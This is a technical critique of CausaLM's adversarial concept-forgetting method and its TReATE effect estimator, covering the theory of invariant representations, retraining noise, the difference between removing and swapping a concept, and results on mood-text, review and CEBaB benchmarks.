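Partial forgetting relaxes the limit. If $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the error rates for the control in texts with and without the treated concept, then

$$e_1 + e_0 \ge |P(K=1\mid C=1) - P(K=1\mid C=0)| - d$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the representations of the two groups of texts are, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they do not overlap. If the groups are the same size, the best attacker has an accuracy of $(1+d)/2$. For the invented articles, the accuracy for the politician can therefore exceed the best attacker's by at most 20 points. Lowering the attacker's accuracy from 80% to 60% reduces the accuracy for the politician by at least 20 points.

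Complete forgetting can therefore spoil the effect estimate. For example, an encoder could give each article one of two vectors, with each vector going to half of the articles with harsh adjectives and half of the others. An attacker could then learn nothing about the adjectives from the vectors. But if this encoder also separates the politicians as well as the limit allows, the average change in the probability of "negative" is 0.20, about six times the 0.03 for the encoder that keeps the politician intact.

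Zhao and Gordon observed the trade-off in census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and an adversary to predict the person's gender. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least that much.

| Weight of the adversary | Error rates for men and women, added | Gap in the rate of "high income" predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 |
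| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely reduced the gap but caused most of the increase in error. By their theorem, the errors must add up to at least about 0.20 when the gap is zero, and training produced more error than that. A weight above the 1 used in CausaLM therefore might not have produced cleaner forgetting.

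*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) works out which combinations of accuracy and forgetting a representation can achieve. The result is exact for predicting numbers but only partial for predicting classes. The paper uses this result to show that existing methods fall short of the best possible trade-off.

How much this conflict matters for CausaLM depends on the pair of concepts. The part-of-speech head is trained only on words that are not adjectives, so its labels don't indicate which words are adjectives. An encoder could in principle satisfy both training objectives by giving adjectives vectors that resemble those of nouns, verbs and other words. The conflict is also small if gender and race are close to independent in the mood texts. Feder and colleagues varied the treated concept's correlation with the classifier's label, but did not systematically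 vary its correlation with the control concept. Their good results for the controls are therefore weak evidence about strongly correlated concepts.

### Conditional forgetting

The requirement that fits CausaLM's purpose is conditional. The representation should contain nothing about the treated concept beyond what the controls reveal. If the representation determines the control, its information about the treated concept splits into two parts:

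$$I(Z;C) = I(K;C) + I(Z;C\mid K)$$

The first part comes with the control, so the encoder cannot remove it without damaging the control. The encoder should remove the second part, which is what an attacker who already knows the control could still learn about the treated concept. Among the articles about A, for instance, the attacker should do no better than by guessing "harsh" every time. The published loss penalizes both parts, because its adversary tries to predict the treated concept across all texts at once.

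*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single adversary with two. One is trained only on examples where the variable to be kept is 0, and the other only on those where it is 1. If neither can distinguish the groups, the lower bound on the error disappears, and perfect prediction of the variable becomes possible again. In fairness research, the single adversary's goal is called demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the group. The goal with two adversaries is called equalized odds, which requires this independence only among people with the same true outcome. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) had already linked different adversarial losses to these definitions.

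For CausaLM, one adversary would train on the articles about A and the other on those about B. Four in five articles about A contain harsh adjectives, so the first adversary could do well by always guessing "harsh". Zhao and colleagues correct for this kind of imbalance by giving the rarer group more weight. Each article about A without harsh adjectives would count four times, and if forgetting succeeded, the adversary's best prediction would be a 50% chance of harsh adjectives.

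Choosing the adversary's training data can achieve the same thing. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) reports that this data determines which definition of fairness the training enforces, and that balanced data works much better than a random sample. If the adversary were trained on equal numbers of articles for all four combinations of politician and adjectives, the two concepts would be independent in its data, so forgetting the adjectives would no longer conflict with keeping the politician on that data.

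Zhao and colleagues got encouraging but mixed results. On records of criminal defendants, every method lost accuracy as the adversary's weight rose, and their full method lost the least. On census data, the full method's errors increased considerably, which they attribute to giving both income classes equal weight when only a quarter of the people had high incomes. Both datasets are tables, and neither experiment estimates a concept's effect in text. Conditional forgetting also becomes harder with more controls, since ten yes-or-no controls have 1,024 combinations and many of them would have few or no texts.

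It also makes the estimate too low, because a classifier that can no longer use the adjectives can partly rely on the politician instead. In the invented example, this is why the average change is only 0.03, rather than the 0.05 it would be if the politician and the adjectives were independent. This error is still much smaller than the 0.20 that came with complete forgetting.

### Concepts that cause other concepts

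So far the control has been a concept that should stay fixed when the treated concept changes. If the treated concept causes the other one, whether to keep the other fixed depends on which effect we want to estimate. When we study adjectives, the politician is a confounder and needs a control head. When we study the politician, the adjectives are partly a consequence, because columnists choose them to suit their subject. Keeping the adjectives fixed gives the politician's direct effect, without the part that works through word choice, while letting them change gives the total effect.

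Feder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a clinical note and a classifier that decides whether a patient should stay in hospital. In their first graph, depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts all influence the doctor's recommendation, which then generates the note. Forgetting depression therefore also changes what the encoder represents about the recommendation. They say that the estimate covers both the direct effect of depression and its indirect effect through the recommendation. But in the graph as they describe it, depression reaches the note only through the recommendation, so the whole effect would be indirect. A control head for the recommendation would counteract the change the analyst wants to measure.

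The effect of the recommendation itself is even harder to define. In this graph, everything in the note comes from the recommendation, so a note without a recommendation would be blank.

In the second graph, depression is the only cause of the recommendation. Feder and colleagues conclude that neither concept's effect can be estimated, because nobody can tell what the doctor would have recommended if the patient had not been depressed. If the recommendation always follows from depression, the correlation limit leads to the same conclusion, because the two concepts agree in every note. Completely forgetting depression would then leave the recommendation no easier to predict than without the note. Conditional forgetting would have nothing to remove, since depression can already be inferred from the recommendation. The encoder could stay unchanged, and the estimated effect would then be zero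 however heavily the classifier relied on depression.

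## From two encoders to an effect estimate

TReATE, the estimate that Feder and colleagues compute from the two classifiers' predictions, stands for textual representation-based average treatment effect. Its per-text version, TRITE, adds up the absolute differences between the two predictions for a text $x$ over all classes $l$:

$$\mathrm{TRITE}(x) = \sum_{l}\big|z^{O}_l(x) - z^{CF}_l(x)\big|$$

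Here $z^{O}_l(x)$ is the probability of class $l$ from the classifier on the original encoder, and $z^{CF}_l(x)$ is the probability from the classifier on the counterfactual encoder. Equation 10 in the paper averages this over the test set $I$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TReATE}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{TRITE}(x_i)$$

The table shows this calculation for three invented reviews, with adjectives as the treated concept. Each group of three numbers gives the values for negative, neutral and positive.

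| Review | Original encoder | Counterfactual encoder | Difference | TRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | +0.20, −0.05, −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | −0.20, 0, +0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | +0.05, 0, −0.05 | 0.10 |

TReATE is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30. The scale runs from 0 to 2, because any probability lost by one class is gained by another and so is counted twice. With two classes, an estimate of 0.40 means that each probability changes by 0.20 on average. The paper confusingly describes TRITE as the average of the differences over the classes, but the formula and a worked footnote both use the sum.

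### One classifier per encoder

In the experiments, each encoder has its own classifier, although the paper's equations use the same letter, $f$, for both. TReATE therefore compares two trained systems on the same text, whereas the ground-truth effect compares two texts in one trained system.

Reusing the original classifier head with the new encoder would not work, because the head was trained on the original encoder's vectors. Suppose the original encoder stores sentiment in the first number of its vector and further training moves it to the second. The old head would still use the first number, so its predictions would change even though the encoder had lost no information.

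A new head solves this problem but can also hide the effect the analyst wants to measure. Suppose every negative review contains both harsh adjectives and the word "refund", and the original classifier relies only on the adjectives. It gives these reviews a 0.9 probability of being negative, which drops to 0.5 if an editor deletes the adjectives. Summing the absolute changes in both classes' probabilities gives an effect of 0.8. After the encoder has forgotten adjectives, the new head learns to use "refund" instead and also gives 0.9, so TReATE is zero. TReATE measures how different the predictions would be if the classifier had been built without the concept, which can be much less than the existing classifier's reliance on it.

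It also matters whether the encoder's weights change while the classifier trains. Feder and colleagues do not state this in the paper, and the description of their published code does not settle it, but the settings suggest that they froze the encoder. They write that "task specific layers are trained" at this stage, and their classifier is a single layer that takes the encoder's top-layer vectors as input. They also used batches of 128 reviews, compared with 6 when they trained all 12 layers of the encoder. Training only the classifier needs much less memory, which would explain the larger batches.

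If the encoder was frozen, the classifier could not recover information that the forgetting had destroyed. If the encoder was trained too, it would have had 50 passes through the labelled texts in which to relearn the concept, since the adjectives and pronouns are still in the input. Freezing also limits what the results apply to. Many practitioners train BERT's own weights for their task, and a concept may affect those classifiers differently.

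### Shifts that cancel

The formal definition of TReATE, Equation 8, averages the predictions before comparing them:

$$\mathrm{TReATE} = \sum_l \Big|E\big[z^{O}_l(X)\big] - E\big[z^{CF}_l(X)\big]\Big|$$

For the three reviews, the average prediction is (0.367, 0.300, 0.333) with the original encoder and (0.350, 0.317, 0.333) with the counterfactual one. The absolute differences add up to 0.033, one ninth of the 0.30 from Equation 10. Forgetting the adjectives lowers the harsh review's probability of "negative" by 0.20 and raises the enthusiastic review's by the same amount, so the two shifts cancel in the average.

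Equation 8 never gives a larger value than Equation 10, because the size of an average is at most the average of the sizes. The two are equal only if no class has texts that shift in opposite directions. Cancellation is likely for sentiment, because adjectives push harsh reviews one way and enthusiastic reviews the other.

The average of the signed shifts is enough for someone who only reports the share of negative reviews, since shifts in opposite directions cancel. The average of their sizes is better when individual labels matter, because a shift in either direction can give someone's review the wrong label. The experiments use the average of the sizes for both TReATE and the ground-truth effect, so the comparison between them is consistent.

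Goyal and colleagues proposed CONEXP, the main baseline in the experiments. It compares the average prediction for texts that contain the concept with the average for texts that do not. The two sets of texts are not paired, so Feder and colleagues can only take absolute values after averaging.

A low CONEXP value is therefore not always a sign of confounding. Suppose the classifier gives half of the reviews with many adjectives a 0.9 probability of being positive and the other half 0.1, while it gives half of the reviews without adjectives 0.6 and the other half 0.4. Both groups average 0.5, so CONEXP is zero. But if deleting the adjectives moves 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4, the effect on every review is 0.6.

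### Differences that come from retraining

Two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical networks, because the starting weights of new layers and the order of the examples are random. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, adds more variation. If the encoder is frozen and the head is a single layer, most of the variation between the two systems should come from the encoder's extra training.

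Taking absolute values makes this variation look like an effect. Suppose a concept has no effect on a two-class classifier, but retraining raises the probability of "positive" by 0.05 for half of the texts and lowers it by 0.05 for the rest. The signed average is zero, but TRITE is 0.10 for every text, so TReATE is also 0.10, however large the test set is.

Now suppose that forgetting the concept raises every probability of "positive" by 0.02, an effect of 0.04. With the same noise, half of the texts shift by +0.07 and half by −0.03. The average absolute shift is 0.05, so the estimate is again 0.10. If the true shift is 0.20, the texts shift by 0.25 or 0.15, and the estimate of 0.40 is correct. The noise acts as a floor that hides small effects and leaves large ones almost unchanged, so subtracting the floor from an estimate does not correct it.

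Feder and colleagues compute the confidence intervals in the journal article from the spread across test texts. The intervals therefore indicate how the result might change with other texts, but not how it might change with another training run.

The ground-truth effect has no retraining noise, because both versions of a text go through the same classifier. But it may still have a floor above zero, even if gender itself has no effect. When a sentence about a woman is changed to one about a man, the new name is drawn at random from a list. If the classifier treats individual names differently for reasons unrelated to gender, taking absolute values includes those differences in gender's measured effect.

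Measuring the floor in TReATE requires a comparison encoder that went through similar training without forgetting anything. Feder and colleagues use BERT-MLM, which they trained further on the same texts with only the masked-word task. Their estimate TReATE(O, MLM) compares the classifier on BERT-MLM with the one on the original encoder.

This comparison would capture two differences between the original and counterfactual encoders other than forgetting: random variation between runs, and the counterfactual encoder's extra training on product reviews or mood texts. If TReATE(O, MLM) were 0.10, an estimate of 0.12 for gender would be weak evidence that the classifier uses gender at all.

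Feder and colleagues mention other results with BERT-MLM in a footnote, including TReATE(MLM, CF), which compares BERT-MLM with the counterfactual encoder. They never published these values because the results are "very similar" to the published ones.

Noise alone could produce that similarity. In this invented example, no encoder has forgotten anything, and the numbers are the probabilities of "positive" in a two-class task.

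| Text | Original | BERT-MLM | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each pair of columns differs by 0.1 on two of the three texts, so TReATE is 0.133 for every pair. Ruling out this explanation would require TReATE(O, MLM) to be clearly lower than the estimate for the counterfactual encoder.

The published estimates give a rough upper limit on the noise. If retraining is equally likely to raise or lower a prediction, whatever the concept's effect, then on average the estimate can't be below the noise floor. The lowest estimate on the mood texts is 0.040, for race, which suggests that the noise floor in that experiment was at most about 0.04. Noise of that size would matter little for a strong effect, but it could account for nearly all of an estimate close to 0.04.

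Even BERT-MLM would not be a complete control, because its training includes no adversary. A stricter test would be to train an encoder to forget something irrelevant to the classifier's task, such as the day of the week in the mood texts. Any effect estimated from that encoder would be a side effect of the procedure.

### Size without direction

The absolute values also discard the direction of the effect, as in the modified causal concept effect. With more than two classes, the number doesn't show which classes gained probability and which lost it.

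As a result, an estimate can match the ground truth even when the forgetting has failed badly. Suppose the original classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.60 for a sentence about Sara and 0.50 for the same sentence about Dan. The ground-truth effect is 0.20. Now suppose the classifier on the counterfactual encoder gives 0.70 for Sara and 0.40 for Dan. Both predictions have moved by 0.10, so TReATE is also 0.20, even though the gap between the genders has grown from 0.10 to 0.30.

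The analyst can recover the direction of the effect from the same predictions, without further training, by averaging the signed differences for each class separately for texts about women and texts about men. Averaging over both genders together could make the differences cancel.

### Removing a concept and swapping it

TReATE compares a representation that contains the concept with one that does not, so it measures a removal effect. For gender and race, however, the ground truth is a swap effect, the change in prediction when the name Sara is changed to Dan or a European name to an African-American one. Even with perfect forgetting, these two effects would usually differ in size.

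A classifier might give "joy" a probability of 0.60 for sentences about women and 0.50 for otherwise identical sentences about men. After perfect forgetting, the two versions of a sentence have the same vector. A head trained with cross-entropy does best by predicting the share of joyful texts among all texts with that vector. That share is 0.55 if the original probabilities match the true shares of joyful sentences and the data contains equal numbers of sentences about women and men.

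Each prediction therefore moves by 0.05, while a swap moves it by 0.10. With two classes, the removal effect is 0.10 and the swap effect is 0.20. More generally, let $z_f$ and $z_m$ be the original predictions for the female and male versions. If forgetting moves both to the midpoint, then for each class

$$\Big|z_f - \frac{z_f+z_m}{2}\Big| = \frac{|z_f - z_m|}{2}$$

so the removal effect is half the swap effect. The CausaLM paper does not derive this relationship.

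The fraction is smaller when the numbers of texts about women and men are unequal. If 90% of the texts with a given vector are about women, the shared prediction becomes 0.59. Predictions for women move by 0.01 and those for men by 0.09. The average change is 0.018, or 18% of the change that a swap causes. For a share $\pi$ of women, the fraction is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest when $\pi$ is one half.

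Feder and colleagues built this imbalance into one version of the mood data, in which 90% of the joyful texts and 10% of the others are about women. Where the emotion word makes the mood unmistakable, the removal effect in this version would ideally be only 18% of the swap effect.

The removal effect can also exceed the swap effect if the new prediction lies outside the range of the old ones. Suppose the extra training on mood texts helps the classifier use the emotion word, and the new classifier gives 0.70 for both Sara and Dan. The predictions then move by 0.10 and 0.20, so TReATE is 0.30, while the swap effect is 0.20. The estimate then includes an improvement in how the classifier uses emotion words, which is unrelated to gender.

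Feder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch as a limitation and plan to address it in later work. Their framework treats a concept as either on or off, so it cannot change a person in a text from female to male. They add that deleting gender from an English sentence is not feasible, since words such as "he" and "her" carry it. They say the estimates still come close to the measured swap effects.

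That reply is weaker than it sounds, because perfect forgetting on balanced data should give about half the swap effect if the predictions move to the midpoint. An estimate close to the full swap effect therefore suggests that something else contributed to it, such as retraining noise, the extra training on the classifier's texts, or collateral loss, and the close agreement may be a coincidence.

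For adjectives, the ground truth is itself a removal, made by deleting every adjective from the review. This is a better match, but making adjectives absent still differs from making them unknown. After deletion, the text visibly has no adjectives, which is unusual, since the median review in each category has about 14 adjectives for every 100 other words. The original classifier may respond to their absence, whereas the counterfactual encoder should produce the same representation whether or not the adjectives are there.

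Feder and colleagues also define the example-based average treatment effect, which is conceptually closer to TReATE. It compares predictions for real texts with predictions for texts written as if the concept had never existed. They don't compute it, because such texts were too hard to generate.

### What "counterfactual" means here

The name "counterfactual encoder" suggests a stronger claim than the method can support. Pearl distinguishes counterfactual questions from questions about interventions, which concern the new outcomes a system produces after an intervention. A counterfactual question is about one outcome that has already occurred, and what would have happened in that same case if something had been different. Answering it requires holding fixed the chance events that helped produce the actual outcome.

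*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to models that write text. Such a model gives each possible next word a score. One way to choose a word is to add a random number to each score and take the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's usual probabilities.

Suppose "he" has a score of 1.0, "she" has a score of 0.5, and the model writes "she". The random number for "she" must have been more than 0.5 higher than the one for "he". Someone then alters the model so that both words have a score of 0.8. With new random numbers, the altered model writes "she" half the time, which is the result of the intervention. With the original random numbers, it must write "she" again, which is the counterfactual for that sentence.

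For longer texts, Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced the observed text, then run the altered model with the same numbers. This lets them compare a text with its counterfactual and look for unintended changes. In their experiments, interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated text. Their method depends on an assumption about how the model uses randomness, because two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals.

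CausaLM's goal is counterfactual in this strict sense. In the paper's causal model, a text depends on its concepts and on a noise term $\epsilon_X$, which stands for everything about the text that the concepts leave open:

$$X = g(C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_k, \epsilon_X)$$

According to Feder and colleagues, the counterfactual encoder should represent two texts alike if they share this noise term and every concept except the treated one. If one text is "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the other would be the same sentence about Dan.

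The procedure changes the encoder for all texts at once and then passes the original sentence through it, without inferring the noise term or producing the other text. Ravfogel and colleagues class changes to a model's internal representations as interventions, and by their definitions CausaLM's change to the encoder is one too. Feder and colleagues make a similar connection when they compare their approach to what Pearl calls process control, which means intervening on the process that a treatment affects.

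A single TRITE value therefore measures only how far the two trained systems' predictions for one sentence differ. If it is 0.40 for the sentence about Sara, an analyst cannot conclude from it what the original classifier would have predicted if the sentence had been about Dan. To find that out, the analyst can write the sentence about Dan and run the original classifier on it, as the authors did for their ground truth.

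## How close the estimates come to known effects

Feder and colleagues compared TReATE with the ground-truth effect for adjectives, gender and race, and their estimates were within 0.04 of it every time. Two of the researchers later helped build CEBaB, a harder test on which most other methods performed better than theirs.

### Two datasets with known effects

The first dataset combines film reviews from IMDB with product reviews in four categories: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each review is labeled positive or negative. The combined set has 10,000 reviews, with 1,000 of each label in each of the five categories. The adjective experiments apparently used a larger set. Their training, development and test sets total 58,000 texts, which equals the 8,000 product reviews plus all 50,000 film reviews in the IMDB data.

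Deleting the adjectives is an easy way to make counterfactual reviews, but it can leave ungrammatical sentences. For example, "The table is lovely" becomes "The table is", and the classifier's prediction may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing opinion. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The second dataset, the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), consists of the 33,738 mood texts, each labelled anger, sadness, fear or joy. It extends a corpus of 8,640 sentences, built from 11 templates, that Kiritchenko and Mohammad published in 2018 to detect gender and racial bias. The original sentences contain little more than a name and an emotion word, so a classifier trained on them could memorise which words go with which mood.

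To prevent this, Feder and colleagues wrote 42 longer templates that also mention places, relatives and times of day. They included emotion words that fit several moods and added 13 filler sentences. For each mood, three of the filler sentences appear five times as often as the other ten. They then made two counterfactuals for every text, one changing gender (Sara might become Dan) and one changing race (Sara might become Nia).

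Both datasets come in three versions, which differ in how strongly the treated concept correlates with the label.

| Treated concept | Balanced | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Topic | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.127 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.245 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.242 |

For adjectives, the gentle version leaves out the half of the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives. The aggressive version also leaves out the half of the positive reviews with the lowest share. For gender and race, the authors picked the names to create the correlation. In the aggressive gender version, 90% of the joyful texts and 10% of the others are about women.

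Using the concept helps a classifier trained on an aggressive version predict the label, so the ground-truth effect should be larger in that version. However, the test texts change along with the training texts. The positive reviews that remain in the aggressive adjective version have more adjectives to delete, which could increase the measured effect even if the classifier stayed the same.

### What the authors found

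The table compares the ground truth with three estimates, on TReATE's scale from 0 to 2. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, then removes from the representation the direction the classifier uses. Feder and colleagues ran it only for gender and race.

| Concept | Version | Ground truth | TReATE | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
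| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
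| Race | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

TReATE gives the closest estimate in every row. Its average error is 0.024, compared with 0.19 for CONEXP. It also ranks the nine effects correctly, except that it makes the balanced race effect slightly larger than the gentle one.

TReATE overestimates all five effects of 0.210 or less and slightly underestimates all four of 0.345 or more. The adjective estimates are 3% to 7% too low. The gender estimates are 15% to 45% too high, and the balanced race estimate is more than three times the true value. Retraining noise would produce this kind of overestimate, because it inflates estimates of the smallest effects most.

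The estimate for balanced race has an error of 0.032, which is larger than the 0.014 error from assuming that race has no effect. The true effect nearly doubles between the balanced and gentle versions, while the estimate falls from 0.046 to 0.040. On this data, a TReATE of about 0.04 is therefore almost useless for deciding whether a classifier uses race. The method is much better at detecting when race has become important, as in the aggressive version.

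The choice of test texts does not explain most of these errors, because the confidence intervals for TReATE and the ground truth do not overlap in six of the nine rows. For balanced gender, the interval is 0.110 to 0.140 for TReATE and 0.082 to 0.090 for the ground truth. The gender and race rows also compare a removal with a swap. On balanced data, an ideal removal would give about half the swap effect, which for gender is 0.043, while the TReATE estimate is 0.125.

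CONEXP looks especially bad for adjectives, probably mainly because the opposite shifts in harsh and enthusiastic reviews cancel in its averages. Confounding is unlikely to be the main reason, since adjectives have almost no correlation with the label in the balanced version. The gap between 0.385 and 0.010 is therefore weaker evidence for the benefit of a causal method than it appears.

CONEXP's value for balanced race may also be a misprint. The reported 0.080 does not fit its confidence interval, and 0.008 would fit better, although the paper describes the value as an overestimate. If 0.008 is correct, CONEXP's error in that row is 0.006, well below TReATE's.

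Feder and colleagues also tried a measure called TPR-GAP, which compares the classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept. For adjectives, TPR-GAP was lowest (0.012) in the aggressive version, where the true effect was largest. A classifier can rely heavily on a concept and still be about equally accurate on both sets of texts, so this measure cannot replace an effect estimate.

INLP overestimates every effect, by a factor of 1.9 to 42. On the balanced data, it also estimates a larger effect for race than for gender, although the true effect of gender is six times as large. INLP's lack of control heads can explain only a small part of its error for gender on the balanced data, because the control concept for gender is race, and changing race moves the predictions by only 0.014.

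INLP may instead have destroyed information about the emotion words. The comparison may also be flawed, because the authors computed INLP's predictions with the default classification algorithm from its published code. If the original encoder used a different classification algorithm, the predictions would differ even if INLP removed nothing. The results are therefore weak evidence that INLP removes concepts badly.

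### Topics, where the true effect is unknown

The topic experiments have no ground truth, because no program can rewrite a film review so that it is no longer about films. Feder and colleagues instead checked whether the estimates were highest where one would expect. They trained the encoders and classifiers on all five categories and tested them on each category separately. They removed the topic most associated with films in one set of experiments and the topic most associated with books in the other.

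To create the gentle film version, the authors deleted half of the negative reviews in which the film topic was below its median. For the aggressive version, they also deleted half of the positive reviews in which it was above the median. They write that this links the topic to positive reviews, but these deletions should link it to negative ones. The direction doesn't affect TReATE because TReATE has no sign.

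| Treated topic | Version | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Balanced | 0.131 | 0.113 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.113 |
| Books | Gentle | 0.207 | 0.191 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.178 |
| Books | Aggressive | 0.656 | 0.176 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.181 |
| Films | Balanced | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.207 |
| Films | Gentle | 0.204 | 0.235 | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.260 |
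| Films | Aggressive | 0.315 | 0.492 | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.605 |

In all six rows, the estimate is highest in the topic's own category. It also tends to be higher in related categories, such as DVDs for the film topic. The authors take this as a sign that the encoder learned to forget the topic.

The sizes of the estimates are harder to believe. The topic model gives the film topic an average probability of 0.281 in film reviews and 0.002 in kitchen reviews, and in the balanced version the topic is almost uncorrelated with the label. Removing it should therefore barely change the predictions for kitchen reviews, yet the estimate for them is 0.147, about 70% of the estimate for films. Most of that value probably comes from something other than the topic, such as retraining noise or the encoder's extra training on reviews. In the aggressive version, a larger effect on kitchen reviews is plausible,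 because the absence of the film topic helps predict the label.

Lost information about opinions could also explain why the estimates peak in the expected category. The topic that the authors mark as the book topic contains opinion words such as "boring" and "slow", just as the film topic contains "bad". Forgetting either topic could therefore change the predictions most in the matching category, even if the original classifier had never used the topic.

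A separate experiment gives better evidence that the classifier relied on topics in the aggressive version. The authors trained classifiers on the aggressive data and tested them on the balanced data, where the correlation no longer helps.

| Concept | Original encoder | BERT-MLM | Counterfactual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |
| Topic | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Gender | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
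| Race | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |

With topics, the original classifier was only 58% accurate on a task where guessing is right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual encoder raised accuracy to 74%. BERT-MLM did slightly worse than the original, so extra training on the same texts does not explain the gain. These results support a large topic effect in the aggressive version, but they can't confirm a particular value such as 0.605.

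### A harder test with edited restaurant reviews

CEBaB, the benchmark by Abraham and colleagues, uses crowdworkers' edits of restaurant reviews instead of templates and deletions. Each edit changes one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. An aspect can be positive, negative or, if the review gives no opinion on it, unknown. Five workers then gave every text an overall rating from one to five stars, and the classifiers learned to predict that rating.

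For 99% of the edits, a majority of the five checkers agreed that the aspect now had the intended value. Some randomness remains because people word the same change differently. In 176 cases, the same review had two edited versions with the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating.

For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the true effect on a classifier $f$ is

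$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}} = f(x') - f(x)$$

where ICaCE stands for individual causal concept effect. This is a list of signed changes, one for each class, and CEBaB calculates it separately for every edit. An explanation method has to predict the list without seeing $x'$.

Abraham and colleagues measure the error in three ways, and lower is better for each. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the predicted and actual changes, and the norm difference compares only their sizes. L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two changes, depends on both direction and size.

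Suppose an edit that makes the food terrible changes the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive by (+0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows scores for two predictions.

| Predicted change | Cosine distance | Norm difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0, +0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| +0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The prediction in the top row is exactly opposite to the true effect, yet its norm difference is perfect. It would also get a perfect score in the tests by Feder and colleagues, because TReATE and their ground truth both add up absolute values, which ignore direction.

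Abraham and colleagues changed CausaLM slightly for this test, keeping the signed difference between the two classifiers' predictions for each text instead of averaging over texts. As in the original experiments, one control head preserved the concept most correlated with the treated one. The results below are for BERT with five star-rating classes, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
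|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random prediction | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The top row is a simple baseline. If an edit would change the food aspect to negative, the baseline finds a real review with negative food and the same values for the other three aspects. The estimated effect is the difference between the classifier's predictions for this review and the original. Abraham and colleagues judged this baseline the best overall, although S-Learner has a lower L2 error here. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect values, then changes one of those values to estimate the effect.

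CausaLM predicts the direction of a change better than chance, but it predicts the size no better than random, including with two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. CONEXP, which did worse than TReATE in the original tests, does better than CausaLM on all three measures here. A change from good food to bad food usually lowers the predicted rating, so the shifts do not cancel out as they did for adjectives.

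With an LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM's L2 error and norm difference were both 0.76, and its cosine distance was 1.00. A method that always estimated almost no effect would produce this pattern, so the forgetting may have hardly changed the LSTM's predictions.

### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. The original tests compare average effects, so errors on individual texts can cancel. Suppose a concept has a true effect of 0.4 on one text and none on another, and the method estimates 0 and 0.4. Both averages are 0.2, so the average estimate is correct even though the estimate for each text is off by 0.4. Abraham and colleagues tested effects on individual texts rather than averages, so their results don't contradict the close averages in the original tests. They do show that a close average is no reason to trust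 the estimate for a single text.

CausaLM also gives the same estimate for every new value of a concept. If a review praises the food, making the food bad has a different true effect from leaving the food out, but the counterfactual encoder can only forget food, so the estimate is the same for both changes. Of the 9,768 pairs of texts in CEBaB that differ in one aspect, 39% switch that aspect between positive and negative. If each pair is counted once in each direction, only 30% of the changes remove an opinion, which is the kind of change CausaLM can represent.

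The sampling baseline and S-Learner receive the new value of the aspect and use predicted values for the other aspects. CONEXP receives both the old and new values. CausaLM and INLP receive neither, so it is fairer to compare them with each other than with the sampling baseline.

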